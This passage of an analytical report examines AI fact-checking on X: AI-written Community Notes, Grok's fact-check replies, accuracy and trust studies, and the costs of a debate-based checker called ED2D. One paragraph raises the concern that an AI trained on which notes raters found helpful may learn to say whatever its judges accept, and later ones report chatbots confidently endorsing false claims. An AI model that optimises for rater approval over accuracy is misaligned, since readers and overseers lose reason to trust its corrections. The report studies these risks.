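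The most distinctive fault of the AI notes was being unnecessary. Raters who were not fully satisfied gave this reason for 36.6% of AI notes and 25.7% of human ones. Often, the AI note was unnecessary because the AI had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. ED2D could easily have the same problem, since it has no step for deciding whether a post makes a claim.

A helpful rating also doesn't prove that a note is accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of the COVID-19 notes it examined entirely accurate, but that study predates AI writers. X's own AI, the Community Writer, now produces 52% of the notes that appear, and X trained one of its models on which notes people had found helpful. This resembles the situation the single adviser was meant to represent, in which an AI learns to say whatever its judges will accept. Raters who disagree politically should be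 hard to persuade with a partisan falsehood, but they might all accept a well-written mistake on an obscure subject.

Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator, a publication that follows online deception. A fault in one of these programs could affect a large share of the corrections people see.

### Notes that change after criticism

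In February 2026, X introduced notes that Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' objections. This is the closest a widely used system has come to improving a correction through argument. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts.

Notes generally became more helpful as Grok revised them, and suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were associated with the largest gains. Factual corrections and added context were the most likely to appear in the next version. This is encouraging for debate because it suggests that a good objection can improve the final answer. But the analysis of what drove the gains covered only 285 revisions. The objections also were not randomly assigned, so drafts that attracted strong challenges may have been easier to improve.

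These notes still appeared less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, largely because too few people rated them. They also tended to cover posts that had no other notes, and those posts may have been harder or less popular.

### Whether notes reduce sharing

Miller and colleagues cite two studies of what happens after a note appears on a post. One found that reposts fell by 46%, and the other that the spread of misleading posts fell by 62% on average. Experiments that ask people what they would share can't measure these effects. The estimates depend on working out how far each post would have spread without the note, but they are based on real behaviour on a very large scale.

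The total effect is much smaller because most notes arrive late or never. According to earlier research summarised in *Needs More Ratings* (2026), notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement, and 91% of posts with a proposed note never show one. If a note cuts the last 20% of reposts by 46%, it prevents

$$0.20\times0.46\approx0.09$$

or 9% of the total. If only 9% of posts with a proposed note get this benefit, reposts across all of them fall by about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate, since it assumes that all posts spread equally far, but it fits the finding that the introduction of Community Notes reduced overall engagement with misinformation only slightly.

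AI writers may improve these numbers. In the year after X admitted them, the daily number of notes that appear rose by 86%. The Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed a note. But faster writing can't remove the wait for raters. In R Street Institute's data, an AI note took a median of six hours to get a verdict from them, about the same as a human-written one.

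### What people ask Grok

Chatbots avoid the wait because their answers don't need anyone's approval. Renault and colleagues' latest figures show 1,555,275 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025. Grok's median reply time was 2.68 minutes, compared with a median of 21 hours for a helpful note to appear on posts that eventually got one.

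The median reply from Grok had only 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. A chatbot's answer may help the person who asked, but it does little for the thousands who saw the original post. In the sample, 76.8% of people asked Grok only one question of any kind.

These records show who chooses to look for a fact-check, which an experiment can't show if it assigns people to read one. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. People's reactions to Grok's fact-checks also split along party lines when they knew the source, so a debate website might attract mainly one side if people associate it with a particular company or owner.

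People also ask about many true posts. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the main posts that got a true or false verdict, Grok called 51.4% true. Community Notes can't help with these because X does not display notes confirming that a post is accurate, even though contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the sample. ED2D has an advantage here because it can return "true".

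The mix of claims matters for ED2D's accuracy too. If 48.6% of submitted claims were false and ED2D made errors at the same rates as on Snopes25, about 75% of its "false" verdicts would be correct. That is far better than in the earlier example where only a tenth of claims were false. But Grok called another 20% of the posts it answered mixed, and ED2D would have to force those into "true" or "false". (All these proportions rely on Grok's own verdicts, which are not always right.)

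### How often the answers are right

Grok's verdicts on 188 posts agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, according to the latest figures from Renault and colleagues, as quoted by Wack and Warren. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok looks nearly as good as a professional by this measure, but the fact-checkers' frequent disagreement also shows how hard these posts were to classify. The gap was larger in an earlier version of the study, with 100 posts, where Grok's public replies agreed with a fact-checker's verdict 54.5% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

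Grok's answers are often hard to check. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. ED2D gives users the passages it retrieved, but they have to read much more to use them.

The answer can also depend on which chatbot people ask. Renault and colleagues found that when Grok and Perplexity both rated a post, their verdicts agreed only 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other false.

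News that nobody has checked yet is especially hard for chatbots to assess. Since February 2026, Full Fact has routinely asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about claims just before publishing its articles on them. Some models said footage was from Iran or Israel when it wasn't, and at least one accepted a fake council poster as official. Debating agents would face the same difficulty, because there would be no published correction for them to retrieve.

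### Friendly wrong answers and verification buttons

Field records can't show what someone privately believes after reading an answer, and they don't show whether the person wanted one. Wack and Warren's AI coder, for example, classified 24.4% of requests to Grok as rhetorical or as containing no question. Experiments are still needed to find out what makes people trust a wrong answer.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a health assistant, which then gave them false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the assistant more credible when it was more conversational. Designers who turn a debate into a friendly chat to make it easier to read may therefore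 also make its false claims more credible.

Liao and Sundar also tested a small warning icon, a required verification button, and an optional one. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the choice did so. Those people may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the optional button may not explain the whole difference in trust. Because the assistant's information was always false, the experiment doesn't show whether checking would also reduce trust in correct answers.

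This suggests that a general notice on ED2D's website about AI errors would have little effect. A prompt to open the most important source before seeing the verdict might work better, but Han and colleagues have not tested one.

### Whether chatbots displace human fact-checking

Participation in Community Notes fell after Grok began answering posts in March 2025. Indicator describes a paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that used the trend from the previous three months to project participation in the next three, then compared the projection with actual participation. The numbers of requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all lower than projected.

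Grok may have caused this decline by giving people an easier option, but other changes on X at the same time could also have contributed. Renault and colleagues saw a similar decline and said that their data could not establish the cause. Bobek and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often users asked Grok about a post and whether it later got a helpful note. This doesn't rule out Grok as a cause, because volunteers might have lost interest in the whole programme rather than in particular posts.

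If displacement is real, it could eventually make the chatbots worse too. The R Street Institute found that AI note writers often cite Reuters, Snopes and other organisations whose staff do the original reporting. An automated debate would also depend on this reporting.

### The cost and delay of a debate

Han and colleagues do not report what an ED2D debate costs or how long it takes. The design requires at least 15 model responses per debate: one to classify the subject, eight speeches and six responses from the judges. Writing profiles, summarising the debate and sorting evidence could easily double that number.

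In Pavlíček and colleagues' test, the debate-like Tribunal used 17,244 tokens per claim and a single judge used 3,754. At those rates and an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, answering all 1.56 million requests that Renault and colleagues counted would cost roughly $27,000 with the Tribunal and $6,000 with the single judge. ED2D would probably cost several times more than the Tribunal. That might be too much for a small charity, but it would not be a serious obstacle for a large platform.

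X already uses many model calls to write one note. Its Community Writer can produce six drafts for a post, three from each of two models, and then run ten or more checks on the best ones. In June 2026, among the posts with the most user requests, it drafted notes for 6,938, submitted notes on 1,969 and had a note displayed on 206.

Computing time is also a minor part of the delay. A debate of 30 model calls, run one after another at five seconds each, would take two and a half minutes, which is about Grok's median reply time. People who asked Grok to verify a post did so a median of six hours after it appeared, so a few extra minutes would barely affect how far it had spread. Reading the debate would burden the user more than waiting for it.

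Human attention is the main resource Community Notes uses. R Street Institute calculated that raters supplied 304 ratings for every AI-written note that appeared and 908 for every human-written one. At its estimate of a minute and a half per rating, that is about 7.6 hours of volunteers' time for each AI note and 22.7 hours for each human note.

It also estimated that AI writers had contributed between $577,000 and $3.4 million worth of professional labour in seven months. That range appears to count all 31,464 AI notes, most of which never appeared. Counting only the 5,673 that did gives roughly $104,000 to $625,000. The low end barely exceeds the cost of rating unnecessary AI notes, which R Street Institute puts at about $103,500.

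A debate about whether a post needs a note could therefore be worth the computing power if it spared volunteers from rating enough unnecessary notes. This would be fairly easy to test with X's data, by randomly assigning some drafts to a debate before submission and comparing how many ratings each displayed note required with and without a debate.
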